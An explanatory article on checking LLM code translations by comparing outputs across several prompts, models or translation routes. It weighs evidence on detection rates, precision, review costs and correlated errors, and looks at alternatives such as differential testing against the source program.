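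Disagreement was a weak signal or no signal at all in two cases. On BigCodeBench, where a task may have several valid outputs, the AUROC was only 0.67, even though He and colleagues had adapted the comparison to allow for this. On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, the AUROC for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.48, no better than guessing. The model solved 95% of these problems, leaving so few failures that a handful of cases could change the result substantially. On the hard problems, its AUROC was 0.84. Translation with a strong model is more like the easy problems, because errors are also rare, and there is too little evidence from those problems to show whether the signal works.

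Other signals can supplement disagreement. Because one wrong token can break a whole program, the first signal in *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) is the average entropy of the five most uncertain tokens in a single program. In the division example, most of the uncertainty may lie in the choice between `i` and `Math`, and an average over all tokens would dilute it. For Qwen3-14B, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.728, which matched the best existing method in the comparison that requires several programs, while using less than a third of the computation.

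The paper's second signal is the agreement among ten plans the model writes in ordinary language. The third is the share of ten tests, also written by the model, that the program passes. Together, the three signals reached an average AUROC of 0.776 across five models, compared with 0.696 for the best method adapted from work on ordinary language. A version of the third signal could also be used in translation, where the source program, if it still runs, can supply the expected outputs.

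*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains small classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether its programs would differ in behaviour, which avoids generating several programs each time. One version makes the prediction before the model has written any code. This method requires access to the internal state, which commercial models don't usually provide.

### How many flags are right?

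A developer who receives a flag wants to know how likely the translation is to be wrong. That likelihood is the precision, and it depends on how common errors are as well as on the check. If e is the error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

Precision = d·e / (d·e + f·(1 − e))

Suppose a check detects 60% of wrong translations and flags 5% of correct ones. These rates are assumptions for the sake of the example. In the translation test of Gao and colleagues, GPT-5 had an error rate of 2.1% and Llama-3.1-8B one of 50.4%. For 10,000 translations by each model, the check would give these results:

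| | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations | 210 | 5,040 |
| Wrong translations flagged | 126 | 3,024 |
| Correct translations flagged | 490 | 248 |
| Precision | 20% | 92% |
| Wrong translations not flagged | 84 | 2,016 |
| Error rate among unflagged translations | 0.9% | 30% |

With GPT-5, four out of five flags are false alarms, although the check is equally good in both columns. It flags 5% of correct translations and 60% of wrong ones, but correct translations are so much more common that they make up most of the flags. The flags are still useful, because the 616 flagged translations include 126 wrong ones, while 616 chosen at random would include about 13.

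With Llama-3.1-8B, almost every flagged translation is wrong, but so are 30% of the translations that pass the check. High precision therefore doesn't show how safe it is to accept the unflagged translations.

The example probably overstates precision for the weaker model, because it assumes the same false-alarm rate for both models. A strict check flags a correct translation whenever another prompt produces one that behaves differently, which happens more often when half of all translations are wrong. If the false-alarm rate for Llama-3.1-8B were 40%, precision would fall to 60%.

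Published precision figures need to be accompanied by the share of tested programs that were wrong. Sharma and David tested an entropy threshold on a balanced set of correct and wrong programs, which they created by randomly removing many of the wrong ones. The threshold classified 81.2% of the programs correctly, but its accuracy and precision would be different on a set with mostly wrong programs or hardly any. They also report that accepted wrong programs made up only 0.01% of cases. The benchmark has 831 problems, so a single case would be at least 0.12%. The reported 0.01 is probably a fraction, which would make it 1%.

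### Choosing a threshold

Flagging any disagreement, instead of allowing one program to differ, raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The right threshold depends on what the developer does with the accepted translations.

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* shows how much a very low error rate can cost. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 50 programs for every LiveCodeBench problem, and the method looked at the share of the 100 programs in the largest group. On the 212 problems with only one valid output, the results were:

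| Rule | Problems answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer from the largest group | 100% | 49% |
| Threshold set for at most 2% errors | 36.8% | 2% |
| Threshold set for no errors | 15.6% | 0% |

Single programs were wrong 65% of the time, but some of the improvement from that to 2% comes from choosing the largest group, before any threshold applies. The result of no errors is based on only 33 answers, and a method with a true error rate of almost 9% would have a 5% chance of getting all 33 right. The thresholds were also tuned on the same problems used to test them, so they would probably do worse on new ones.

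A check that rejects most wrong programs doesn't guarantee that the programs it accepts are reliable. The threshold that He and colleagues chose for GPT-4o mini accepted only 6.4% of the wrong programs and sorted 74.5% of all programs correctly. Since about half of the model's programs were wrong, these figures imply that the check flagged roughly 45% of the correct programs as wrong and that about 11% of the programs it accepted were wrong. A developer who needs fewer errors among accepted translations can use a stronger model, which produces a smaller share of wrong programs.

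A threshold set for one model may not suit another, so a developer who switches models should set it again. In the functional clustering experiments, the researchers also set a separate threshold for each model so that the model kept its usual accuracy. GPT-4o then gave wrong answers on 4.1% of the problems, and GPT-4.1, the more accurate model, on 9.5%.

### The cost of human review

Human review is worth its cost if

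probability that the translation is wrong × cost of a missed error > cost of a review

Suppose a review costs $25 and an error that reaches users costs $500 on average. Review then pays off if the translation has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. In the GPT-5 example, it pays to review the flagged translations, which are wrong 20% of the time, but not the unflagged ones, which are wrong 0.9% of the time. In the Llama-3.1-8B example, even the unflagged translations are wrong 30% of the time, so the developer should review everything and use the check only to decide what to review first.

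A stricter threshold is worthwhile only if reviewing the extra flags prevents more damage than it costs. Suppose a stricter rule raised detection for GPT-5 from 60% to 80% and false alarms from 5% to 20%. Overall precision would be 7.9%, still above the 5% needed. But the rule would add 1,510 flags per 10,000 translations, and only 42 of them, or 2.8%, would mark wrong code. The extra reviews would cost about $37,800 and prevent $21,000 of damage.

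The calculation assumes that a reviewer always recognises an error. If reviewers found only half of the errors in the translations they read, the chance of error would have to be above 10% for review to be worthwhile. He and colleagues measured the computing time of their check, about 5.7 seconds per task, but not how quickly or accurately people would handle its flags. A 15-minute review costs far more than a few extra programs, so it can be cheaper to generate another five translations of a flagged function before anyone reads it. If they all agree with the original choice, the flag may have come from a chance error in one output. The developer should still run the source program on the input that caused the disagreement, if possible.

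## When do several prompts agree on the same mistake?

An agreement check misses an error that every prompt produces. This is most likely when the error comes from something the prompts share. They all go to the same model, and if that model has learned a wrong rule about one of the two languages, rewording the request may not correct it. They also contain the same source program, so its unusual operators, misleading names and outdated comments can lead to the same error each time.

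Suppose a developer translates 1,000 functions with three prompts, and each prompt gives a wrong translation 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three prompts fail on the same function is

0.2³ = 0.8%

which means about 8 functions in the batch. Now suppose that half of each prompt's errors fall on functions that defeat every prompt. There are then 100 such functions. Each prompt also fails on 100 of the other 900, and if those errors are independent, all three coincide on 900 × (1/9)³ ≈ 1 function. The three prompts now fail together on about 101 functions, or 10% of the batch.

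If wrong translations of the same function always behave alike, the check gives these results:

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three translations correct | 512 | 632 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 101 |
| Flagged | 480 | 267 |
| Error rate among unflagged translations | 1.5% | 13.8% |

Each prompt produces 200 wrong translations. The check catches 192 of any one prompt's errors if errors are independent, but only 99 if half are shared by all the prompts. It also raises fewer flags when errors are shared, so the batch with more undetected errors looks more reliable. Adding two more prompts would cut the number of functions that all the prompts mistranslate from 8 to less than 1 if errors were independent, but the 100 shared errors would remain if half were shared.

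If three prompts yield three different wrong translations of a function, the check flags the function. The number of functions for which every prompt yields a wrong translation is therefore an upper limit on the number of errors the check misses.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Some systems had only two programs and treated a difference between their results as a warning. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, where the signals turned red if two control programs gave different results. Engineers expected large gains in reliability because they assumed that separately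 written programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper tested that assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a single set wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

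The programs were very reliable on their own. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a course at one university can't explain them.

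About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round. In another case, programmers checking whether three points lie on a straight line tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. Comparing the two could therefore have exposed the fault on the other 194 inputs, even though both programs contained it.

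The 1,255 joint failures don't show how many errors a comparison would have missed. Each program returned 241 values for every input and counted as failing if any of them was wrong, so two failing programs could still have given different outputs. Knight and Leveson warned that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, but they did not reject it.

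### The same test with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can use tools and correct their own work. Twenty-three models, run through five agent systems, wrote one program apiece in each of three programming languages. Of these 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on one million random inputs. On 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

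Most of the failing programs contained the same geometric mistake. Some of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs worked out the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has radius 13. If the limit is 6, a correct program reports that the points fit and a faulty one reports that they don't. There are only two possible answers, so programs that get the condition wrong agree with each other.

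Using another programming language gave little protection against shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages, where each program had failed at least once, and found that 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The models probably misunderstood the geometry, which is the same in every language. A source program might have prevented the mistake by supplying a correct algorithm. But translation has an equivalent problem when a model misunderstands what an instruction in the source language does.

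Majority voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. The shared mistake was much harder to outvote. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed on 429 inputs and a group of three on 419.

### Does a new prompt change which tests fail?

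The agents all received essentially the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how rewording those instructions would affect the results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of the prompt, the model and the programming language separately. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, so the results are for code generation rather than translation. One prompt was a plain request, another asked the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest.

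If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of tests that both fail is

E = F₁F₂ / T

Their score is the number of shared failures above this expectation, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests. The expected overlap is 1.6 tests and the standard deviation is 0.8. If they fail the same 4 tests, the score is (4 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 3. Independent failures would give a score of 0 on average.

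The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on extreme ones, such as the largest input a problem allows. Some of that increase may come from the larger number of extreme tests, because two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. On ordinary inputs, pairs of programs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model. The difference between pairs from different prompts and pairs from the same prompt was only 0.03.

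Nogueira and colleagues also simulated a majority vote among three programs and calculated how much of the possible gain it achieved:

Share of the possible gain = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

Here R_single is the average reliability of the three programs on their own, R_vote is the reliability of their vote, and R_independent is what the vote would reach if they failed independently. The results were:

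| What the three programs had in common or varied | Same for all three | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The 0.27 in the top row is the relevant figure for a developer who sends several prompts to one model. The groups in that row achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, even though they could contain different prompts and languages. Groups with the same prompt did better because they could contain programs from different models.

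These three prompts differed more than ordinary paraphrases do, so the errors from simple paraphrases would probably overlap even more. A prompt that warns of a particular risk might correct an error that the others share, but the experiment didn't include one.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall measurements of a grid, such as its width and height, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues see this as a sign that apparent variety can be misleading. An agreement check can still expose a common fault if the fault's effects differ from program to program, because programs that fail on different inputs disagree on some of them.

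### When the most popular answer is wrong

A majority vote fails more easily than an agreement check when many prompts lead to the same mistake. Suppose a model writes one wrong program half the time and a correct one 30% of the time, while its other programs are all wrong in different ways. As the developer generates more programs, the common wrong one becomes more likely to win the vote. If the programs are independent draws, a check that requires five programs to agree would accept it in only 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of cases. In nearly all other cases the programs would disagree, which would warn the developer to review the translation.

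Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, call the tendency of models to produce similar wrong programs the "popularity trap". Ten open models each wrote ten candidate programs per problem, and the researchers kept only ten of the 100 candidates. They used 525 bugs from the collection Defects4J, where the task is to repair a faulty Java function, and 454 code-generation problems from LiveCodeBench. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten kept programs passed its tests:

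| Programs kept | Defects4J bugs solved | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The ten most similar to the rest | 25 | 103 |
| One from each model | 97 | 169 |
| Ten chosen to differ from each other | 164 | 160 |
| All 100 | 205 | 185 |

The best single model solved 112 bugs and 155 problems. Keeping the most similar programs solved far fewer, which looks like strong evidence against following the majority.

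However, much of the difference comes from the scoring, which requires only one of the ten programs to succeed. Ten different programs therefore have more chances than ten nearly identical ones, which amount to little more than one attempt. The researchers also compared the programs using CodeBLEU rather than by behaviour, so their result doesn't show that a vote based on behaviour would fail as badly. Launer and colleagues got more correct answers by choosing programs by behaviour than by using single programs.

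Repair may also be especially prone to agreement on wrong answers, because every candidate starts from the same faulty function. Candidates that change very little will resemble each other and leave the bug in place. Translation has a similar weakness, because all the translations follow the same source program. A line-by-line translation that keeps a misleading operator can closely resemble the other translations and still be wrong.

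### Do different models make different mistakes?

A developer can replace some of the prompts with requests to another model. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, each of the twelve models achieved more of the possible voting gain when its programs were grouped with other models' programs than when they were grouped only with each other. In three-program votes, the best pair was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash; together they reached 0.59. Adding a second model also reduced false alarms in Wei and colleagues' agreement checks.

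In the example with 1,000 functions, suppose that using different models reduced the shared part of the errors from a half to a quarter, while each model still failed 20% of the time. All three translations would be wrong for about 54 functions instead of 101, which is still far more than the 8 expected if the errors were independent.

Different models don't fail independently either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to agree more on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong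 answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

The percentages don't carry over directly to code. A multiple-choice question may have one wrong option that is far more tempting than the others, whereas a program can be wrong in many ways. Mistakes in an answer key also make two models that are right count as agreeing on an error. When a program returns only true or false, however, two wrong answers have even less room to differ than they do on a multiple-choice question.

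Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern for code, where their stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. However, Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers were the same, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so a developer who wants to combine two current models should measure how often they make the same mistakes on programs that already have good tests.

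A weaker second model does less harm in a check than in a vote. In the voting experiment, the strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. In a check, the developer can keep the stronger model's translation and use the weaker one only to look for differences. The weaker model's mistakes then cause unnecessary reviews but don't end up in the finished program.

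Another option is to keep the same model and change how it reaches the answer. This works only if the alternative method is good enough. In experiments by Tai and colleagues, for example, translating through a plain-language summary failed so often that most disagreements with direct translations would be false alarms.

### Altered source programs

Rewording the instruction does not remove misleading material from the source program, so every prompt variant contains the same misleading material. Some of it is accidental, such as an old comment left in place after a programmer changes a function. An attacker who can edit the source program could also add misleading names, comments or unused code.

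Wu and colleagues, whose survey lists prompt ensembles among the possible defences, tested how six models translate altered programs. They took 200 examples from each of two benchmarks and used five prompting strategies: a direct request, step-by-step reasoning, an explanation of the code before the translation, one example translation, and four examples. The CoTR benchmark covers translation between Java and Python. Its alterations, such as exchanging one kind of loop for another or rewriting a condition, do not change what the program does.

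For CoTR, the researchers calculated the drop in performance as

RD@1 = 1 − RP@1 / pass@1

where pass@1 is the score on the original programs and RP@1 the score on the altered ones. If a model translates 80% of the originals correctly and 72% of the altered programs, RD@1 is 1 − 0.72/0.80 = 0.10. Averaged over the five strategies, the results were:

| Model | Java to Python, pass@1 | RP@1 | RD@1 | Python to Java, pass@1 | RP@1 | RD@1 |
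|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.058 | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.058 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.078 | 0.803 | 0.748 | 0.069 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.824 | 0.760 | 0.078 | 0.746 | 0.697 | 0.066 |
| o3 | 0.889 | 0.784 | 0.118 | 0.821 | 0.740 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.852 | 0.739 | 0.133 | 0.795 | 0.716 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.880 | 0.765 | 0.131 | 0.558 | 0.384 | 0.383 |

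Most of the drops are between 6% and 13%. The three models that reason before they answer, o3, Gemini and Qwen3, lost more than the other three. Qwen3's translations from Python to Java are the exception, with a much lower score on the original programs and a much larger drop. (The formula gives 0.31 for the average scores in the table. The printed 0.383 is probably an average of the drops for the separate strategies.)

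The tests required a static Java method without a surrounding class, and Qwen3 often broke this rule. Prompts with example translations reduced the problem, but they may have helped only by showing the required format, so the improvement isn't evidence that Qwen3 understood the code better. In an agreement check, a developer could avoid such failures by accepting methods with or without a surrounding class when extracting the code.

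Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the model and only a little on the prompting strategy. They base this on a comparison using the other benchmark, CodeRobustness, which covers Java and C#. Some of its alterations delete part of the program or rebuild the text in a different order, so they can change what the program does. The researchers measured how much the translation's BLEU score fell after these alterations. If a line is missing from the source program, a faithful translation will lack it too, and its BLEU score may fall even though the model made no mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the prompt affects correctness.

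Even if every strategy lost the same amount, they could fail on different programs, and an agreement check would then flag many of the errors. Wu and colleagues report averages for each strategy and don't compare the translations of individual programs, so their results don't show how many errors the strategies shared.

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, misleading text lowered models' scores more than changes to a program's structure did. The 16 models had to predict a program's output without running it, which tests code understanding rather than translation. Their scores fell by an average of 14.1% on altered programs. Renamed variables, rewritten conditions and unused code together lowered scores by 9.5%, while misleading comments and misleading print statements each lowered them by about 16%.

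The models varied widely around this average. GPT-4o's scores fell by 20.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1%, and GPT-5's not at all. But reasoning before answering did not always prevent a drop, since misleading comments alone lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 27.6%. The best models may now handle this kind of alteration well, but these results do not show that their translations are equally robust.

Old business software written in COBOL needs particular care because much of it is private, so models have seen little of it in training. Before moving such a system to Java, a developer can make altered copies of some typical programs, translate the copies and the originals, and measure how much the results change. If one kind of alteration causes most of the changes, cleaning up the code before translation may remove the problem.

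An agreement check also can't find faults that were already in the source program. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues had the six models translate 199 programs for security-related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, found vulnerabilities in 80.3% of the originals and 65.0% of the translations. Many of the flaws in the translations were probably in the originals too. A faithful translation keeps the source program's behaviour, including its bugs, so translations from several prompts may agree on a vulnerability because they are all correct.

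### Varying the source program as well as the prompt

If the source program causes the shared error, a developer can give the model different versions of the program. One might keep the original text, another might use neutral variable names, and a third might leave out the comments. These changes do not alter what the program does, so correct translations should still behave the same. Alternatively, the developer can normalise the program by cleaning it up in the same way for every prompt.

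Suppose a misleading comment causes a wrong translation 80% of the time under any prompt, and the model fails only 10% of the time without it. If the errors are otherwise independent and wrong translations behave alike, three prompts give these results:

| Source program | All three translations wrong | Error rate of the translation to be used |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in all three prompts | 51% | 80% |
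| Comment removed from one of the other two | 6.4% | 80% |
| Comment removed from all three | 0.1% | 10% |

Removing the comment from one prompt makes the error much easier to detect, but the developer still has to correct it. Removing it from every prompt prevents most of the errors, so normalisation works better if the developer knows what kind of text is misleading.

The developer usually doesn't know which names or comments are misleading, and they often help. The variable name `price_in_cents` gives the model information that `v1` does not. In the code-generation experiments by Akli and colleagues, a vaguer description lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score only when the function name also became less informative. A complete source program should make up for some of that loss, since the code still shows what the function does. Even so, normalising names and comments in every copy could replace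 an occasional error with a general loss of accuracy. Keeping the original in at least one prompt avoids this risk.

Wu and colleagues suggest normalising names before translation, but they did not test it. Their CoTR results give an idea of how many false alarms varying the source program would cause. GPT-4o's score from Java to Python fell from 0.891 to 0.839, so at least 5.8% of its correct translations became wrong when the source program was altered. A check that compared translations of the original and altered programs would flag those correct translations, provided the test inputs exposed the difference. For o3 the figure would be at least 11.8%. Simple renaming may cause fewer false alarms than the alterations in CoTR.

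The changes to the source program must also not alter its behaviour. An automatic renaming tool is less likely to do so by accident than a language model that rewrites the whole function. If the source program still runs, the developer can test each altered copy against it, but could then test the translations the same way.

Varying names and comments can't remove an error caused by the model misunderstanding the language. For example, if the model misunderstands `//`, renaming the variable in `i // 10` doesn't help because the operator stays the same. A fair test of the method would compare three prompts with the same source program, one prompt with three versions of the program, and three runs of one unchanged prompt.

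## Has the check been tested on code translation?

No one seems to have published an experiment that translates programs with several differently worded prompts, flags the translations that disagree, and counts how many of the flags are right. Wu and colleagues recommend this check, but the one paper they cite for it tested something else. The closest evidence comes from methods that produce several translations of a program and run them to choose one, though most of these methods use tests rather than agreement to choose.

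### Where the recommendation comes from

Wu and colleagues reviewed 149 papers on AI for code. In their section on translation, they list prompt ensembles with agreement checking, or multi-prompt evaluation, as a defence, along with rewriting the input into a standard form and training the model on altered programs. They cite only the 2023 paper by Jiao and colleagues for the prompt ensembles, and they don't describe how the check would work or how many errors it would catch.

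Jiao and colleagues were studying benchmarks, and their complaint was that most test items were too easy. On a widely used set of 1,000 Java functions to be translated into C#, a small model called CodeT5 reproduced the reference translation exactly 681 times, partly because more than a quarter of the set followed one pattern for handling web requests. They therefore built G-TransEval, a benchmark of 400 functions in five languages, sorted by what the translator has to know. The last two columns give the share of GPT-3.5's translations that passed the tests:

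| Type | What has to change | Samples | Java to Python | Python to Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Keywords and names, such as `boolean` to `bool` | 125 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| Syntax | Structures, such as the form of a loop | 125 | 93.6% | 84.8% |
| Library | Calls to library functions | 125 | 94.4% | 85.6% |
| Algorithm | The method itself, such as a loop that becomes a function calling itself | 25 | 72.0% | 64.0% |

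Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a one-sentence instruction followed by the function to translate. They kept one translation per sample from GPT-3.5 and one from StarCoderBase, an open model. With only one translation from each model, an agreement check has nothing to compare, so the paper can't show whether the check works.

A suggestion near the end of the paper may explain the citation. Jiao and colleagues found that older models with different training had different strengths. From Java to C++, TransCoder-ST, which learned from unpaired code, got 97.6% of the token-level translations right but only 40.8% of the library-level ones. CodeT5, trained further on matching pairs of programs, scored 90.4% and 48.0%. Jiao and colleagues proposed "ensembling" such pre-training approaches to combine their strengths, but left this for future work. A prompt ensemble differs because it leaves the model's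 training unchanged. The paper's only majority vote was among three of its authors, to settle disagreements when they marked translations by hand.

The advice may still be good, but the citation gives no evidence for it.

G-TransEval would be a reasonable place to look for that evidence, since every function has unit tests. Its difficulty now depends heavily on the languages. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026) reports that the model DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 92.86% correct over 20 translation directions, with scores from 74.17% to 99.92%. The three lowest scores all pair Python or JavaScript with C++ or C#. Jiao and colleagues had already found that translation is hardest from languages like Python and JavaScript, where programmers don't declare types and the model has to infer them. In the best direction, only about one translation in 1,200 is wrong, which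 is too few errors to show much about whether disagreement finds them.

### Studies that compare prompts but not their translations

The robustness experiment by Wu and colleagues came close to testing the check directly. Each model translated each program five times, once with each prompting strategy. Every model except o3 ran at temperature 0. The direct and step-by-step prompts differ by one sentence, and all five prompts end with the same format instructions. To test the check, the researchers would have had to run each program's five translations on the same inputs and count how often the outputs differed when the direct prompt's translation was wrong and when it was right. They instead reported each prompt's average score.

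Other researchers have also scored translations from different prompts without testing the agreement check. In *Polyglot*, Vieira, Shah and colleagues had seven open models translate C programs into Java, Python and Rust with three prompting strategies, and evaluated one translation per program. They chose not to generate several translations and select among them because this would add more variables. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) compares prompts as different as Pan and colleagues' minimal request and a two-step version that first turns the code into a description. Aljagthami and colleagues varied the style and the human language of the prompt.

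All of this is multi-prompt evaluation, the other half of the recommendation. It doesn't show which translations to distrust, and neither do the fairly stable translation rankings that Gao and colleagues found.

A different experiment could use the programs in *Polyglot*, which has at least six correct C solutions for each of 1,535 programming problems. If a problem has only one valid output for each input, correct translations of its solutions must all produce that output, even if the solutions use different methods. This experiment would vary the source program much more than renaming its variables does.

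### Translating by way of another language

Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *InterTrans*, varied the route instead of the wording. A model can translate Python directly into Java, or first into Rust and then into Java. Their method works as follows:

1. List every route from the source language to the target language that takes at most four translations.
2. Start with the direct route and continue with longer ones, reusing any step that two routes share.
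3. Run each finished program against an existing test suite.
4. Stop at the first program that passes.

With six languages there is one direct route, and each added step multiplies the number of routes by four. Allowing up to three added steps gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 routes.

The researchers compared this with ten direct translations from a single prompt, counting a success if any of the ten passed the tests. The models were three open ones. CodeNet is a large collection of contest programs, and HumanEval-X contains the HumanEval tasks in several languages:

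| Model and benchmark | One direct attempt | Ten direct attempts | InterTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, CodeNet | 25.7% | 34.6% | 60.8% |
| Code Llama, HumanEval-X | 60.5% | 71.3% | 89.7% |
| Magicoder, CodeNet | 48.2% | 49.0% | 87.3% |
| Magicoder, HumanEval-X | 65.9% | 66.9% | 95.4% |
| StarCoder2, CodeNet | 35.0% | 41.0% | 84.4% |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval-X | 48.9% | 51.0% | 82.5% |

Across three benchmarks, the lead over ten direct attempts ranged from 18.3 to 43.3 percentage points. Some of that lead comes from having up to 85 attempts instead of ten. But with only the five routes that use at most two translations, Code Llama still solved about 80% of HumanEval-X, compared with 71.3% for ten direct attempts. Changing the route must therefore have helped in itself.

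Nine more attempts with the same prompt raised Magicoder's success rate by only about one percentage point, so an agreement check based on repeated sampling would have had little chance of comparing a wrong translation from this model with a correct one.

In one example, translating a Python program into Java through Rust removed an error. The program tests whether a number is in a list. In the direct Java translation, the model used `Arrays.asList(...).contains(...)` on an array of plain integers. Java treats that whole array as a single item, so the test never finds the number. The Rust version used a set instead, which the model then translated correctly into Java. The last step therefore started from a program without the feature that the model had mistranslated. An intermediate language can also introduce errors, for instance if the model mistranslates Python's `//` into Rust and then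 copies the mistake into Java.

The results give a rough idea of how many errors a check could detect by comparing routes. In the part of the experiment that tested all the routes, Magicoder solved 47.2% of the CodeNet problems by direct translation and 87.3% by at least one route. Another route therefore produced a correct program for about three quarters of the failed direct translations. Comparing the two programs' outputs would have exposed the error if the the test included an input that the direct translation got wrong.

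It is unknown how often the check would flag a correct direct translation. With 85 routes, it would do so for many programs because at least one route would go wrong, but a developer would more likely use two or three. Macedo and colleagues tested every route even after one had succeeded, so their data could be used to measure how such a check performs, but they used it only to study which intermediate languages to choose and how many. The models they tested are also old, and a stronger model would make fewer errors that translating through an intermediate language could correct.

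### Repeated runs, runtime profiles and repair

*BabelCoder* (2025) describes a translation pipeline and reports the results of five independent runs of the whole pipeline. At least one run succeeded for 93.3% of the translations, which is higher than the success rate of any single run. Some errors therefore appeared in only some of the runs, and comparing the runs could have exposed them. The other 6.7% of translations failed in all five runs. An agreement check might miss the errors in these translations, although five failed programs can still fail in different ways.

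Repeating a pipeline takes more model calls than repeating a prompt. A translation that goes through all four of *BabelCoder*'s stages takes about 15 calls if every repair works on the first try, and up to 29 otherwise. Five runs at 15 calls each would take about 75 calls, whereas five direct requests take five. Translations that succeed in the first stage can need as few as two calls per run.

Wu and colleagues also cite a 2024 method by Yoneda, Hatano and Nishiyama that selects among candidate translations by their runtime profile. The profile can include the order of a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. Comparing these calls could catch a translation that fails to write its report to disk. It would not help with the division example, because `i / 10` and `Math.floorDiv(i, 10)` make no system calls that would distinguish them.

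They describe two further systems, GlueTest and UniTrans, as reusing tests across languages for majority voting. Macedo and colleagues instead describe UniTrans as generating test cases and sending the error messages back to the model so it can repair its translation. On a benchmark of short functions in C++, Java and Python, UniTrans improved GPT-3.5's results in all six translation directions. The largest gain was from Python to Java, where the share of correct translations rose from 74.9% to 81.3%. (The six UniTrans scores average 89.3%, not the 87.9% printed in the table.) These results support testing and repair but provide little evidence about voting.

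### Comparing each translation with the source program

If the source program still runs, a developer can give it and a translation the same inputs and compare their outputs, which is known as differential testing. The developer can then mark each translation right or wrong on a given input without comparing it to the other translations.

The benefit is greatest for shared errors. Take again the 1,000 functions that a developer translates with three prompts, where each prompt fails on 20% of the functions and half of those errors are common to all three. If the test inputs expose every error and the developer plans to use one particular prompt's translations, the two methods compare like this:

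| | Agreement check | Comparison with the source program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations caught, out of 200 | 99 | 200 |
| Correct translations flagged | 168 | 0 |

If developers can check translations against the source program, they can use the extra prompts to get more candidates instead of to measure agreement. At least one of the three translations is correct for 899 of the functions, and this check lets the developer find it. A majority vote would return a correct translation for only 869, and a single prompt for 800. *InterTrans* uses its routes in the same way, but checks the translations with a test suite instead of the source program.

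A difference in output can also help with repairing the translation. *Guided Debugging of Auto-Translated Code Using Differential Testing* (2025) is based on the idea that the lines responsible for the difference are closely related to the translation error. Simply comparing which lines ran in each program isn't enough, because the two languages have different libraries and the two programs may be built differently.

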